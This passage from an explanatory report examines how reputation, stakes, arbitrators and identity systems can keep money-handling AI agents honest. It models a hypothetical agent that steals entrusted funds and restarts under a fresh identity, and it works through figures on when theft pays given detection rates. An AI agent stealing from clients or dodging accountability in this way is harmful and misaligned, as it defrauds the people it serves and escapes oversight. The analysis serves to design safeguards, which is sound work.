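| 50% of the time | 20 | 0 |

If an arbitrator does no better than chance, honest agents have no reason to report violations. A more careful arbitrator preserves that incentive, but its investigations cost money and may not be worthwhile for small disputes.

### AI agents with replaceable identities

These are becoming practical problems for AI agents that sell services and handle money. An agent's owner may be able to abandon it and start another at little cost. Gatta and colleagues model an agent that attracts more business as its reputation grows. In each period, the agent can either work honestly for a fee or steal some of the money clients have entrusted to it and start again with almost no reputation.

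A better reputation increases both what an agent would lose by stealing and how much it could steal. In the main numerical example, the agent earns 6 cents in fees per period for each dollar it handles and could steal 70 cents. If it values income 10% less for each period of delay, earning those fees forever is worth 60 cents today. That is less than it could steal, so the temptation to steal grows with its reputation. If it discounts income by only 5%, the fees are worth $1.20, and a better reputation makes it more trustworthy. These figures assume that reputation changes very slowly.

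One remedy is a stake, a deposit proportional to the money an agent handles, which the agent loses if it steals. Gatta and colleagues assume that an agent that steals always loses its stake. The table uses their figures with the 10% discount and a cost of 3% per period for locking up the stake. The last column allows for thefts that remain hidden. All amounts are per dollar handled and leave out the cost and value of starting again.

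| Stake | Value of honest work | Value of theft, always detected | Value of theft, detected one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.60 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| $0.20 | $0.54 | $0.50 | $0.66 |
| $0.50 | $0.45 | $0.20 | $0.60 |

If the institution detects every theft, a stake of 20 cents is enough to make honest work more valuable than theft. If it detects only one in five, theft is always the better choice, and a larger stake widens the gap because the agent pays to lock up the stake in every period of honest work but rarely loses it when it steals. With these figures, increasing the stake helps only if the institution detects more than 30% of thefts. Gatta and colleagues also find that a larger stake never increases an honest agent's effort and may reduce it.

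Early data on public reputation records suggest that reports about AI agents are hard to trust. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), since updated, examines ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and recording feedback on the Ethereum blockchain and related networks. By 1 September 2026, ERC-8004 had 530,266 registrations and 505,567 pieces of feedback. The feedback came from only 21,872 addresses, an average of 23 pieces each, and one person can control many addresses. A client who only checked whether an agent had reviews would not notice this concentration, although it doesn't prove that the feedback is false.

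Linking agents to their owners would make fake identities harder to create. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that these links can reveal private information, so the approach may not suit every use. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says it is too early to tell whether identity systems for agents will be effective or practical at scale.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity system in China that hides an agent's owner from the businesses it deals with. Only a legally authorised body can identify the owner. It could pursue the owner after the agent had gone, so a sanction could exceed the deposit the agent left behind. Owners would have to trust the body not to misuse its access, and somebody would still have to detect the violation first.
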